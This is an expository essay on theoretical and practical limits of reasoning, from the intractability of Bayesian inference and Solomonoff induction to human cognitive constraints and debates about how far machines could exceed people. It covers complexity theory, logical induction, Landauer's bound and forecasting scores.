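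NP is a class of problems whose solutions are easy to check. A sudoku, for example, can take a lot of trial and error to solve, but anyone can check a finished grid quickly (Quanta Magazine, 2023). "Easy" here means that the time needed grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size, such as its square or cube. A problem is NP-hard if an easy method for solving it would give an easy method for solving every problem in NP. Most computer scientists believe that no such method exists (written P ≠ NP), but nobody has proved it. The Computational Complexity blog post *Respect the P v NP Problem* (June 2026) still treats the question as open, and argues that AI and other advances in computing already provide most of the benefits P = NP would bring, while leaving encryption unbroken.

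Calculating a probability in a belief network can be as hard as finding a party guest list that meets a long list of conditions. A host might be choosing from 300 acquaintances, with conditions such as "invite Ann or Ben, or leave out Carla". Checking whether a guest list meets the conditions is easy, but finding one that does is NP-hard. The problem can be turned into a belief network in which a fair coin toss decides whether each acquaintance is invited. The network has a variable for whether the resulting list meets each condition, and combines these step by step into a final variable for whether it meets them all. The probability that the final variable is true is the number of acceptable lists divided by 2^300. This is above zero exactly when an acceptable list exists, so anyone who could always calculate it quickly could also tell quickly whether the host's problem has a solution.

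NP-hardness concerns the worst case. If P ≠ NP, no method is fast on every belief network, but some method could still be fast on most of them, or on all those anyone needs to use.

### Does it help to approximate?

In 1993 Paul Dagum and Michael Luby proved that it is NP-hard even to approximate a probability, given some evidence, to within any fixed error below one half.

Suppose a machine could quickly estimate any such probability to within 0.49. The host uses it to estimate the probability that Ann is on the list, given that the list meets every condition. If the estimate is above 0.5, the true probability is above 0.01, so at least one acceptable list includes Ann, and the host invites her. Otherwise, at least one acceptable list leaves her out, and the host doesn't invite her. The host then does the same for Ben, given the decision about Ann, and so on. After 300 estimates, the host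 has a complete list and can check it. If it breaks a condition, no acceptable list exists. Even estimates this rough would therefore let the host solve the problem.

The evidence makes this hard. Without it, the host could generate 10,000 random lists by tossing the coins and estimate the share that meets the conditions to within about one percentage point. But if only one list in a trillion is acceptable, the host will almost certainly find none among the 10,000, and so learn nothing about how many acceptable lists include Ann. A Bayesian reasoner must often update on improbable evidence.

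This is a problem for the sampling models in the previous section, which assume that people can imagine cases in proportion to their probability given everything they know. For some problems, no fast method of doing that exists. Supporters of Bayesian models of the mind often reply that brains only approximate Bayesian inference. In *Bayesian Intractability is not an Ailment that Approximation Can Cure* (2011), Kwisthout, Wareham and van Rooij accepted that brains might use algorithms of the kind these models propose, but pointed out that the approximations are in general intractable too.

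Kwisthout (2015) notes that finding just the most probable explanation of the evidence, as a doctor does when settling on a diagnosis, is also intractable to approximate. Computer scientists usually count an answer as an approximation if its value is close to that of the best one. A diagnosis that is 90% as probable as the best one could meet this standard and still name the wrong disease.

A better defence of Bayesian models is that the problems people face may have a helpful structure. Exact calculation is feasible, as Kwisthout (2016), in *The Parameterized Complexity of Approximate Inference in Bayesian Networks*, explains, if each variable has few possible values and the network has a small tree-width. Tree-width is roughly the number of variables that a reasoner has to keep track of at once while working through the network. For 300 yes-or-no variables and a tree-width of w, the calculation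 takes about

300 × 2^(w + 1) steps

If the variables form a chain, each influenced only by the one before it, w is 1 and the calculation takes about 1,200 steps. When w is 10, it takes about 600,000 steps, which a laptop doing a billion steps a second would finish in less than a millisecond. When w is 100, the same laptop would need about 2 × 10^16 years.

Nobody has measured the tree-width of the problems that people meet in everyday life. A forum post, *10 quick takes about AGI*, goes further and claims that complexity theory has no practical bearing on the limits of AI or human ability, because its results mainly concern fully general solutions. This is a fair reason not to treat NP-hardness as a limit on any particular skill. But if P ≠ NP, the results do rule out a machine that can update quickly and accurately on any evidence in any network. Any real reasoner has to specialise in certain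 kinds of problem, accept some poor answers, or take a very long time.

### A sequence to fool any program

Even with unlimited time, no program can exactly carry out Solomonoff induction, the Bayesian predictor that considers every computable hypothesis.

No program can implement the Bayesian ideal, and the proof requires no unproven assumption like P ≠ NP. For any program that reads a string of bits and gives a probability for the next one, a second program can run the first and output whichever bit the first gives the lower probability. The first program will never give more than 50% to the bit that comes next, however much data it has read. But the sequence is computable, so the Bayesian ideal makes only a limited number of mistakes on it, roughly the length in bits of the shortest program that generates it.

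Russell and Subramanian imagined a computer with 8 megabytes of memory, which can hold a program of at most about 67 million bits. For any predictor that runs on it, a program only slightly longer than the predictor can generate a billion-bit sequence that the predictor guesses no better than chance. The Bayesian ideal would make at most about 67 million mistakes on that sequence, or one for every 15 bits.

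In 2006 the AI researcher Shane Legg used this kind of construction in *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* to study how complex a good predictor has to be. He measured complexity by the length of the shortest program, and counted a sequence as learned if the predictor eventually stopped making mistakes. A simple predictor can learn some very complex sequences. For example, one that always predicts 0 can learn a sequence that starts with a million random bits and then continues with zeros forever. But Legg proved that a predictor able to learn every sequence up to a high level of complexity must be about that complex itself, even with unlimited computation and data. Some predictors of about that complexity can learn all these sequences.

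So although the definition of Solomonoff induction fits on one line, no short program can learn everything that Solomonoff induction can. This doesn't show that humans are near the limit. A brain has roughly 10^14 synapses, enough for a very complex predictor, and much of what people want to predict may be far simpler than that. The sequences in the proof are also unusual, because each comes from a program that simulates the predictor to make its predictions fail. A clever enough opponent might do this, but ordinary physical processes such as falling apples don't.

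The result does mean that some gap from the ideal will always remain. *Algorithmic Compression via Pretrained Neural Networks*, a review of work on neural networks trained to predict sequences, says these networks approximate Solomonoff induction but are still far from it and will never match it exactly.

### Uncertainty about mathematics

No finite reasoner can work out every logical consequence of its beliefs, because there are infinitely many. In 1936 Alonzo Church and Alan Turing also proved that no program can determine, for every formula of first-order logic (the standard logic of "all" and "some"), whether it is a logical truth. Truth tables always give an answer eventually, but they only work for propositional logic, which is simpler because it lacks "all" and "some".

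Since nobody can be logically omniscient, a reasoner needs another standard for its credences in mathematical claims it hasn't yet proved or disproved. Scott Garrabrant and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute proposed one in *Logical Induction* (2016). They imagine a market with a share for every sentence of arithmetic. A share is worth $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false, so a price of 50 cents represents a credence of 0.5. Each day a theorem prover publishes more results and the reasoner sets new prices. The traders are programs that must choose their trades in polynomial time, the "easy" kind described above. The reasoner is a logical inductor if no trader that risks only a finite amount can make unlimited profits.

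Suppose the reasoner's prices for a sentence and its negation add up to $1.05 every day, like the credences in the first section's Dutch book. A trader could sell one share of each daily, keep 5 cents each time and earn without limit, so a logical inductor can't keep making this mistake forever. It can make the mistake for a while, because the standard allows errors that yield only a limited profit. Under an ordinary Dutch book argument, incoherence counts as irrational immediately, even if no one could find the losing bets in a lifetime.

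If shares in a sentence paid out only when a proof appeared, shares in a sentence that can never be proved or disproved would be worth nothing, and so would shares in its negation. *Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable* (2024) explains how logical induction avoids this. Logical induction calculates the value of a trader's shares under every way of labelling sentences true or false that fits the basic rules of logic and the theorems proved so far. Every labelling makes either the sentence or its negation true, so one share in each is always worth $1 in total, and an unprovable sentence can have a credence above zero.

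The single requirement about profits has many consequences. If an easily computed pattern determines which sentences are true, a logical inductor learns to predict it, often long before it could check the sentences themselves. If the truths look random, it learns their frequency. For example, nobody may ever calculate the 10^n-th digit of π for large n, but unless a fast program can find a pattern in these digits, the inductor's credence that such a digit is a 7 should approach 10%. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017) adds that logical inductors outpace their theorem provers and strongly trust their own reasoning.

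Garrabrant and colleagues gave an algorithm that provably meets the standard, but it is far too slow to use. It sets each day's prices by searching through possible price lists until it finds one that its current traders can hardly exploit. Even ten sentences priced to the nearest cent allow about 10^20 lists, and the numbers of sentences and traders both keep growing. The guarantees also hold only eventually, with no useful limit on how long that takes. The work shows that a computable reasoner can be sensible about mathematics without being omniscient, but it leaves open how sensible one could be with limited time to think.

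### No free lunch

*Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* (Guerzhoy, 2024) summarises the no-free-lunch theorems of machine learning as implying that no model is necessarily better than another on an arbitrary problem. This sounds broader than any of the results above, but the standard versions of the theorems assume that every possible pattern of answers is equally likely, and they score a learner only on cases it hasn't seen.

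Suppose three yes-or-no cases remain, with eight possible patterns of answers. Whatever a learner predicts, it will get all three right in one pattern, two right in three patterns, one right in three patterns and none right in one. Its average over the eight patterns is 1.5 out of 3, the same as for guessing.

These assumptions amount to the prior of the person in the first section who spread their credence evenly over every sequence of coin tosses and learned nothing from 100 heads. Even the Bayesian ideal can't learn anything with that prior. The theorems therefore don't contribute to the universal gap between physical machines and the ideal, but they do show that every successful learner needs some inductive bias, a tendency to favour certain patterns over others. Guerzhoy points out that a good model exists for any particular computable function.

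### Energy and heat

Reasoning in the physical world also requires energy. In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer argued that erasing one bit of information releases a minimum amount of heat:

minimum heat per erased bit = k × T × ln 2

where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the temperature in kelvin. At body temperature, about 310 kelvin, the minimum is about 3 × 10^−21 joules. A brain runs on roughly 20 watts, so it can erase at most about 7 × 10^21 bits a second.

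Estimates of how much computation the brain does vary widely. It has perhaps 10^14 to 10^15 synapses, and each may carry an average of 0.1 to 1 signals a second, which gives 10^13 to 10^15 signals a second. If each signal counts as 1 to 100 basic operations, the brain does 10^13 to 10^17 operations a second. The estimate can rise by several more orders of magnitude if the chemistry inside each neuron also plays an important part in computation.

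If each operation erased one bit, Landauer's bound would allow between 70,000 and 700 million times as many operations as these estimates give the brain. The margin would be smaller if operations typically erase dozens of bits, as arithmetic on ordinary computers can, and a much higher estimate of the brain's computation could remove most of it. But on the lower estimates, the bound allows a machine to do far more computation than a brain on the same power. The bound doesn't show whether anyone could build such a machine or how much better it would reason.

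The bound is also not absolute, because it applies only to erasing information. In 1973 Charles Bennett showed that a computer can in principle do any computation without erasing anything, by keeping enough of a record to run each step backwards. Such a machine would need extra memory and steps, and it would have to run slowly to keep its waste heat low. It would still have to erase some information to correct errors.

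Quantum mechanics sets a different limit, which reversible computing doesn't escape. A system's energy limits how fast it can move from one distinguishable state to another. A kilogram of matter that used its entire mass as energy for computing could perform about 5 × 10^50 operations a second. At one entry per operation, it would still need around 10^32 years to go through the table for 300 variables once.

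### A proof about learning to be human

Brains are physical too, so none of this shows that a machine can't do what a brain does. Van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) make a much stronger claim in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*. They say they have proved that creating a system with human-like or human-level cognition is intractable, and conclude that any AI built in the next few decades will be at best a "decoy".

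In one thought experiment, an engineer called Dr. Ingenia wants to train an AI on examples of what people do in different situations. The examples contain no errors, she can collect as many as she likes, and she may use any machine learning method, existing or future. A program that does what she wants is guaranteed to exist. Her AI doesn't need to copy people closely. If 10 of 1,000 possible responses to a situation are human-like, a random choice is human-like 1% of the time, and her AI only has to beat that by a small margin. Her method may fail most of the time, as long as its chance of success doesn't become negligible as situations get more complex.

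The proof starts from a problem that another computer scientist, Shuichi Hirahara, had shown to be intractable. It presents pairs consisting of a string of bits and a label of 0 or 1, together with a promise that one of two things is true. Either some short, fast program always predicts the label correctly, or no short program does noticeably better than guessing. The task is to find out which. The argument then goes as follows:

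1. Suppose that Dr. Ingenia has a fast learning method.
2. Give it pairs from Hirahara's problem, treating the strings as situations and the labels as behaviour.
3. Test the resulting program on new pairs. Repeat this several times and keep the best program.
4. If the best program does noticeably better than guessing, a perfect program exists. If it doesn't, no good short program exists.
5. This would solve Hirahara's problem quickly, which is impossible, so Dr. Ingenia can't have a fast learning method.

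Guerzhoy objects to the second step. Dr. Ingenia needed a method that works on human behaviour, but the pairs in Hirahara's problem have nothing to do with that, so a method could fail on them and still learn how people act. Human behaviour has a lot of structure that a learner could exploit. For example, people's chess moves follow the rules of chess. In Guerzhoy's view, the proof shows only that no fast method can learn every pattern, which computer scientists have known since the 1980s.

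He supports this by applying the same proof to other tasks. The mathematics would not change if "human-like behaviour" were replaced with "recognising the images in ImageNet", a large collection of labelled pictures. The proof would then show that no machine can feasibly learn to do this, although neural networks do it well. It would also apply to the trivial task of sorting pictures by whether their average brightness is above or below the middle of the scale.

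The theorem covers only patterns whose examples a fast program can generate. The paper seems to treat this restriction as important, but Guerzhoy replies that it still allows patterns no human would produce. For instance, the labels could come from a cryptographic function designed so that nobody can work backwards from its output.

A defender could also argue that people can follow almost any procedure, so some of their behaviour must be as hard to learn as the patterns in the proof. Guerzhoy doubts this, because people have limited working memory and often need pen and paper. If the training data include what they write down, the procedure may become much easier to learn. If the data leave it out, the task may become impossible for the uninteresting reason that the learner lacks information it needs, as it would if it had to predict messages encrypted with a secret random key.

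Guerzhoy's objection seems decisive against the paper's claim to have proved its conclusion. He doesn't claim to have proved the opposite, and human behaviour might still be intractable to learn. To show that, someone would need to define human-like behaviour precisely, prove the result specifically about that behaviour, and show that no learner could have an inductive bias that suits it.

Guerzhoy (2026), in *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism*, adds an argument from evolution. Physical processes on Earth have already produced creatures that use human language. If producing such creatures is intractable, then either P = NP or something exponentially improbable happened. He considers it more reasonable to doubt P ≠ NP than to accept such an improbable event. This argument counts against the claim that human-level minds are intractable to create, but less directly against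 the theorem, because evolution didn't have to learn from examples of human behaviour, and producing a quite different intelligent species would also have counted as success. Children are a closer comparison to Dr. Ingenia. They learn within a few years to talk and act like the people around them, starting from a brain that evolution has given a suitable bias.

In *Why machines will still not rule the world*, Landgrebe and Smith (2026) reach a similar conclusion from a different starting point. They argue that artificial general intelligence is mathematically impossible because human beings are complex systems whose behaviour no model can capture, with or without computers. They also reject two common replies: that neural networks can in theory approximate almost any function, and that AI systems keep scoring higher on benchmarks. Evidence that benchmarks are unreliable might weaken the second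 reply, but it can't show that a task is impossible.

Even if someone proved that no machine could imitate people, that would not show that people reason especially well. A calculator can solve the cab problem correctly without modelling how people would answer it, and imitating their answers would make it less accurate. It could be possible to outperform a reasoner without being able to copy it, and vice versa.

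### Why the limits don't locate human beings

For every program, there are computable sequences on which the ideal does far better, and every physical machine has finite energy and time. Every reasoner would therefore fall short of the ideal even if P = NP and the claim about imitating people were false. But these facts apply equally to a brain, the best possible machine and a pocket calculator, so we can't use them to work out which reasoners are better than others.

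The limits also don't determine how much difference better hardware would make. On a problem that takes 2^n steps for n variables, someone with time for 2^40 steps can handle 40 variables. A machine a million times faster can handle only about 60, because each extra variable doubles the work. On a problem whose variables form a chain, the same machine can handle about a million times as many variables as the person can. The person and the machine are subject to the same limits in both cases. To find out how far people fall short of the best machine, we need facts about human brains and the problems people have to solve.

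## Which limits are peculiar to human beings?

A human brain lasts for less than a million hours, runs on about 20 watts, and can't copy what it has learned into another brain. Griffiths (2020) argues in *Understanding Human Intelligence through Human Limitations* that much of what seems distinctive about human thought is a response to limited time, computation and communication. Other animals also have these limits, but machines don't necessarily have them.

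### One lifetime

An eighty-year life lasts about 700,000 hours, and people sleep through a third of them. Dwarkesh Podcast's *The sample efficiency black hole* estimates that someone who takes in 2,000 words an hour will have encountered about 200 million tokens (words or parts of words) by adulthood. Griffiths notes that the training data for the language model GPT-3 contained over 400 billion tokens, which would take about 5,000 years to say aloud, and later models have had far more.

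People often have much less than a lifetime to learn something. Someone learning to recognise tigers, for example, could not safely wait for thousands of examples. Learning from so few examples requires a good prior. Engineers can often make up for a machine's poor prior by collecting more data, but a person usually can't.

Griffiths thinks that people get their priors largely from evolution, and compares this to metalearning. In metalearning, an inner loop learns each of many tasks from a few examples, and an outer loop adjusts the learner's starting point so that the inner loop does better next time. Evolution corresponds to the outer loop and a single life to the inner one. A child who learns a word from one example is therefore also relying on evolutionary history, which isn't included in any count of the words they have heard.

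The length of a life also affects how long it makes sense to keep trying new things. Suppose a meal at your usual restaurant is worth 7 points, and a new restaurant has a 10% chance of being worth 9 and is otherwise worth 4. Your first meal at the new place will be worth 2.5 points less on average, but the chance that it is better adds an average of 0.2 points to each later meal. Trying it is therefore worthwhile only if you will eat out at least 13 more times after that. So a tourist should stick with the usual place, while someone who has just moved to the city should try the new one. Similarly, people should explore less as they get older, and a creature that lived for a thousand years should explore for longer than we do.

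### One brain

A computer scientist can often tackle a hard problem by buying more computers. People can't add to their brains in the same way, so they have to break the problem into parts, solve each part, and reuse what worked before. Griffiths argues that subgoals, which can seem essential to intelligence, are a way of coping with limited computation. A reasoner with enough computing power could plan all the way to the end without them. Some moves by AI systems seemed alien to Go experts, who couldn't tell what the moves were for. The moves served no intermediate goal, and the programs had chosen them because they slightly improved the chance of winning much later.

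Griffiths's clearest example is the Rubik's cube. Researchers have proved that it can be solved from any position in at most 20 moves. Griffiths describes this solution as a gigantic lookup table with little structure. A complete table would have about 4.3 × 10^19 entries, so real programs combine smaller tables with searching. The fastest human solvers use methods that take about 50 moves but fit in a short booklet. They memorise a few dozen to a few hundred sequences and work through subgoals, such as finishing one side first.

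The brain's share of this shortfall depends on how much time and what tools the solver has. In competitions where contestants have an hour and a pencil and try to use as few moves as possible, good solvers often need fewer than 25.

### No copying

A robot's data can still be used by another robot after the first is destroyed. People have to put what they know into words to pass it on, and this is slow. In 2019 linguists compared 17 languages and found that speakers convey about 39 bits a second on average. At that rate, passing on a gigabyte would take six and a half years of non-stop talking.

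Griffiths sees language, teaching, writing and scientific journals as ways around this limit. Teaching, for instance, gives a learner with little time the most useful data. He also shows how a culture can follow an algorithm called a particle filter to do Bayesian inference that none of its members does. Each person holds one theory, and the next generation chooses whom to learn from based on how well each theory predicted the latest evidence.

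The early experiments used two bags of chips, one 70% red and the other 30% red. Suppose that 50 of 100 people are sure the chips come from the first bag, and the other 50 are sure they come from the second. Someone then draws a red chip. The first theory gave this a probability of 0.7 and the second 0.3, so on average 70 of the next 100 people adopt the first theory and 30 the second. After another red chip, the first theory has about 84 followers. Although every member of this society is a dogmatist, that share matches the ideal reasoner's credence in the first theory, which would also be about 84%.

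Machines can avoid all three limits, since their owners can add data and computers, and can copy a trained system exactly. But some machines will share them. Griffiths gives the example of a space probe that has to act by itself on little power, with a slow connection to Earth. He expects such a machine to need some of the traits that people have.

### Slow neurons and little energy

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *Superintelligence* (2014), compares neurons, which fire at most about 200 times a second, with a processor that runs at two billion cycles a second. When someone recognises a face in half a second, their neurons have time for at most about 100 steps in sequence. A brain makes up for this by using billions of neurons at once, which works well for recognising faces but badly for a long calculation in which each step needs the result of the one before.

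The brain is about 2% of an adult's weight but uses about 20% of the body's energy at rest. Each signal takes a lot of energy, and the neuroscientist Peter Lennie calculated in 2003 that only about 1% of the neurons in the cortex could be highly active at the same time. A data centre that draws 100 megawatts uses as much power as five million brains, so its designers can use methods that need more energy than any animal could get from food.

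People can also keep only a few things in mind at once. The psychologist George Miller put the number at about seven in 1956, and Nelson Cowan lowered it to about four in 2001. These are counts of "chunks", though, and practice can make a chunk bigger. K. Anders Ericsson and colleagues reported in 1980 that a student had raised the number of digits he could repeat back from seven to almost 80 after more than 200 hours of practice. He was a runner and remembered groups of digits as race times. When the researchers switched to letters, he could repeat back only about six, so practice had given him a much better method for digits but had not removed the limit.

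In *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (2024), Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister estimate that human behaviour as a whole runs at about 10 bits a second. A fast typist, for example, hits about ten keys a second, and each character of English carries only about one bit because the text before it makes it predictable. People who solve a Rubik's cube blindfolded must first memorise its position, which takes 65 bits to specify. The record holder memorised it in about 5.5 seconds, or 12 bits a second. The senses, by contrast, take in around a billion bits a second.

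The neuroscientists Britton Sauerbrei and Andrew Pruszynski replied in 2025 that the brain does much more than this. The estimate counts which key the typist chose but leaves out the continuous control of muscles that gets a finger there and keeps the typist upright. It also measures output, and someone who glances at a photograph and says "cat" produces a few bits after processing millions. Those few bits may be all anyone wanted. The figure is therefore a reasonable measure of how fast people make deliberate choices, but not of how well they use evidence.

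### The first species to build a civilisation

None of these figures shows how much better a reasoner would be without the limits, but some writers think evolution provides a clue. Bostrom suggests that humans are probably "the stupidest possible biological species capable of starting a technological civilization", and Yudkowsky has argued along similar lines. Evolution works in small steps, so the first species clever enough for civilisation was probably not much cleverer than it had to be. We have no reason to think that the minimum intelligence needed for civilisation is close to the maximum possible, and it would be a strange coincidence if it were.

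This is a good reason not to assume a ceiling on intelligence just above our level, but it doesn't show how high the ceiling is. If no possible mind had been clever enough to build a civilisation, nobody would exist to ask about the ceiling, so our existence shows only that it is at or above our level.

Evolution also selects for leaving descendants, and it selects for true beliefs only when they help with that. Suppose running from a rustle in the grass does an animal 1 unit of harm, while failing to run from a predator does 1,000. The animal should run whenever the chance of a predator is above 0.1%. It could do this by having an accurate credence and weighing the harms, or by treating every rustle as a predator. Both methods produce almost the same behaviour, and the second needs less brainpower. Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber have proposed that human reasoning evolved largely for persuading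 other people, which would explain why we are so good at finding reasons for what we already think. This supports Bostrom's conclusion, since evolution is unlikely to have perfected an ability that it never selected for directly.

The drawbacks of bigger brains are more of a complication. The human brain is about three times the size of a chimpanzee's. Suzana Herculano-Houzel, who developed a way of counting neurons, found in 2009 that it has about as many as expected for a primate brain of its size. This suggests that much of the difference between human and chimpanzee minds came from having more of the same material, and that adding more might help further. But a bigger brain needs more food and a longer childhood, and may make birth more dangerous. Brains may have stopped growing because the benefits of further growth no longer outweighed these drawbacks. People could then be close to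 the best that evolution could do with an ape, but far below what is possible for a machine, which doesn't have to be born or find its own food.

The premise that civilisation arrived as soon as individuals were clever enough is also doubtful. People who looked much like us lived about 300,000 years ago, but farming began only about 12,000 years ago, and it appeared in several parts of the world within a few thousand years. A changing climate and accumulated knowledge seem to explain this better than a new kind of brain does.

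*Limits to Learning*, a forum post that draws on the anthropologist Joseph Henrich, takes the cultural explanation much further. It attributes nearly everything clever that people do to copying, and claims that humans and chimpanzees differ little or not at all in individual intelligence. European explorers starved in the Arctic because they didn't know how to build igloos and hunt as the Inuit did. Generations of Romans struggled with clumsy numerals without inventing the system that children now learn at school.

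An experiment by Esther Herrmann and colleagues in 2007 gives this view some support. Two-year-old children and chimpanzees did about equally well on tests involving space, quantities and causes, but the children were far better at learning a solution by watching someone. But the post goes too far. In the 1940s, two American psychologists brought up a chimpanzee called Viki in their home, and she learned to say only about four words. The post's explanation would be that she lacked an instinct to imitate, but having or lacking that instinct is itself a difference between individual brains.

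If copying was the ability that made civilisation possible, the argument from being first suggests that people are barely good enough at copying. It doesn't show how close their reasoning is to any limit. The Conversation's *Why comparisons between AI and human intelligence miss the point* argues that AI is much less likely to overtake human achievement because that achievement is collective. But people have to build their collective intelligence by talking at 39 bits a second, and machines that can share what they learn directly could in principle build theirs much faster.

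### How much can people improve?

People's brains are all made of the same materials, but their performance varies widely. AI Impacts' *The range of human intelligence* finds that the best performers on some cognitive tasks are many times better than mediocre ones, though it is unclear how common such differences are or how much learning contributes to them. Intelligence doesn't protect people from every bias. Richard West, Russell Meserve and Keith Stanovich found in 2012 that people with higher cognitive ability were no less likely to think other people more biased than themselves.

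Early attempts to train people out of their biases mostly failed. Carey Morewedge and colleagues had more success in *Debiasing Decisions* (2015). In a single session, participants either watched a video or played a computer game that gave them practice and personal feedback. The games reduced the biases they covered, which included anchoring and confirmation bias, by at least 32% immediately afterward and at least 24% two months later. The videos reduced them by about 19% at both times.

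People might learn to pass such tests without reasoning any better elsewhere, so Anne-Laure Sellier, Irene Scopelliti and Morewedge looked for an effect outside the laboratory. They had business students play the game either before or after analysing a case for a course. The case tempts readers to approve a risky car race by looking only at the evidence that supports it. Students who played the game first were 29% less likely to choose this inferior solution than those who played it afterwards, although nobody had told them that the game and the case were connected.

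Evidence also comes from real forecasts. Between 2011 and 2015, thousands of volunteers took part in a forecasting tournament for US intelligence agencies, in a project led by Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers. They gave probabilities for political and economic events, and the organisers scored the forecasts by squared error. Less than an hour of training in probability, including the use of base rates, improved scores by 6% to 11% over the following year. Each year the organisers put the top 2% of forecasters together in teams. These "superforecasters" stayed ahead, whereas they would have fallen back towards the average if they had merely been lucky. Ville Satopää and colleagues later found that much of the benefit of training came from reducing noise in people's forecasts.

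All these gains count towards the design gap, but they are fairly modest, and nobody has shown that an hour of training gets anyone close to the best a brain can do.

Tools help more. Few people can multiply 4,738 by 2,956 in their heads. On paper, each step of the method children learn requires at most multiplying two digits and adding a carried one, so it fits easily into working memory. Statistics can similarly bring people closer to the Bayesian ideal by replacing their judgement with a calculation. In 2000, William Grove and colleagues reviewed 136 comparisons between experts' predictions, such as diagnoses, and those of a formula or fixed procedure. The formulas were about 10% more accurate on average, and the experts were clearly better in only a small minority of comparisons.

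### Is the ball already round?

François Chollet thinks that people, with their tools, have less room for improvement than many suppose. In a 2026 post quoted in Towell's *Intelligence is a Shape, Not a Scalar*, he says that intelligence, unlike height, cannot increase without limit, and calls it "a conversion ratio, with an optimality bound". He compares raising it to making a ball rounder, since further improvement is marginal once the ball is nearly spherical. Towell reports that Chollet considers people already close to this bound and thinks they can mostly get the speed and memory of machines from tools.

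Chollet's argument rests on a definition from *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), which treats intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills over some range of tasks, given what it already knows, how much experience it gets, and how hard it is to generalise. He is right that if this efficiency has a maximum and someone is at 80% of it, a perfect learner could get only a quarter more out of the same experience.

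It's much harder to establish that people are at 80%, or at any other figure. Nobody can calculate the optimum for learning in general, though researchers have calculated it for some narrower tasks. People are very efficient at spotting a simple pattern they expect, but fall far below the ideal observer when reading a long, faint word. The definition also requires us to allow for what a learner already knows, and nobody knows how much evolution has built into a human child.

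Even if Chollet is right about efficiency, other differences could still be large. If a driver and a machine have learned from the same experience, but the driver imagines one traffic jam while the machine simulates a thousand, the machine chooses better because it does more with what it has learned.

Towell accepts that people learn very efficiently, but objects to the claim about tools. You can write 500 variables in a notebook and look any of them up, but you still have to think about them a few at a time. He argues that you'll therefore never see a pattern that exists in all 500 together but not in any seven of them. His example is AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins. A protein's shape depends on hundreds or thousands of parts that all affect one another, and scientists with notebooks and supercomputers had worked on the problem for decades before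 it.

This claim is too strong as it stands. Imagine 500 switches and a lamp that lights when an odd number of them are up. If the switches are set at random, knowing the positions of any seven, or even 499, doesn't help you predict whether the lamp is lit. But anyone who suspects the rule can check it by going along the row and remembering only whether the count so far is odd or even. AlphaFold runs on chips that do simple arithmetic on a few numbers at a time, and a person with enough paper could do the same. At one a second, though, a trillion multiplications, which is not many for a neural network of this kind, would take more than 30,000 years. So with a notebook, the limit on how much someone can consider together becomes mainly a limit on time. Thinking of the right rule also remains hard, because no small group of switches gives any evidence of it.

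Chollet could reply that AlphaFold is just another tool people can use to make up the difference. But if a program that finds the pattern by itself is such a tool, no machine could be evidence against his claim, however far ahead of us it was.

In 2017 he made the related argument that most of our intelligence lies in our civilisation and that "we are our tools". Morning Coffee's *Will AIs Exceed Human Intelligence?* (2026) accepts much of this, but sees it as a way to make better machines, since many copies of an AI system could also build up tools and a culture.

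### Specialists or universal explainers?

Chollet also emphasises how well people handle the unfamiliar. On the Dwarkesh Podcast, he argued that nobody can prepare for everything because the world keeps changing. In Fast Company Middle East's *A top AI researcher explains the limitations of current models*, he says a human facing an unknown game is "never lost".

In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, Goldfeder, Wyder, LeCun and colleagues (2026) argue that this sort of generality is an illusion. People are good at the tasks that mattered for survival and quick to learn similar ones, but they can't notice what they are unable to think about. One of the paper's examples is Magnus Carlsen, often considered the best chess player ever. He is superb compared with other people, but it isn't particularly difficult to write a program that beats him. He impresses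 us because humans are bad at chess. Walking, which most people find easy, has proved much harder to program than chess.

Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, have replied that the brain, like a computer, is general because it could learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that people never have enough of these, and that a brain can represent only an infinitesimal fraction of all possible functions. But the second limit applies to every physical machine, because a typical function of 300 yes-or-no variables needs a table far too big for any computer. Chess is better evidence of a limit peculiar to human beings, because existing machines play it at a level people can't reach.

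Success at chess also needn't carry over to other tasks. In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) argue against ranking minds on a single scale of intelligence. They expect AI to keep combining superhuman abilities with mistakes few people would make.

The physicist David Deutsch argues in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011) that people are universal explainers, able in principle to understand anything that can be explained. He reasons that any mind that understood something we couldn't would have to be running a program, and a human brain can run any program if it has enough time and something to write on. So the other mind could differ from ours only in speed and memory, and we can add to both with technology.

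One objection is that following a program is not obviously the same as understanding what it does. Someone who spent 30,000 years doing AlphaFold's multiplications by hand would get the shape of a protein, but might have no idea why it was right. Deutsch can answer that understanding is also a kind of computation, so another program must exist that would give the person the explanation as well. The dispute is over whether that program could run in a human brain with a notebook, so that the person understood the result.

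Deutsch's view allows for machines with far better hardware than the human brain, because it concerns what people could eventually explain. If a machine found in a day an explanation that would take people a thousand years, he could still say that it had understood nothing that people couldn't.

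## How much would better reasoning achieve?

How much a better reasoner could add depends on how much of people's error comes from their reasoning and how much comes from irreducible uncertainty. Nobody, however intelligent, can guess the tosses of a fair coin correctly more than half the time on average, but chess programs beat every human champion. Most of what people want to predict or achieve lies between these two cases.

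### Scoring a forecast

Forecasters usually measure error with the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950. It is the same squared distance from the truth as in the accuracy argument for coherence, so a lower score is better. If an event has a true chance of p and a forecaster's credence is f,

expected Brier score = p(1 − p) + (f − p)²

The first term is irreducible uncertainty and the second is the forecaster's own error. When p is 0.7, the first term is 0.21, which is the best expected score anyone can get. Someone who says 0.6 has an expected score of 0.22, and someone who says 0.5 has 0.25. Because the error is squared, being wrong by ten percentage points here makes the expected score less than 5% worse.

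Luck can easily hide a difference that small. If two people forecast 50 unrelated events of this kind, one saying 0.7 each time and the other 0.6, the worse forecaster has about a 22% chance of winning, which happens if 32 or fewer of the events occur. With 1,000 events, the worse forecaster's chance of winning falls to about 3 in 10,000.

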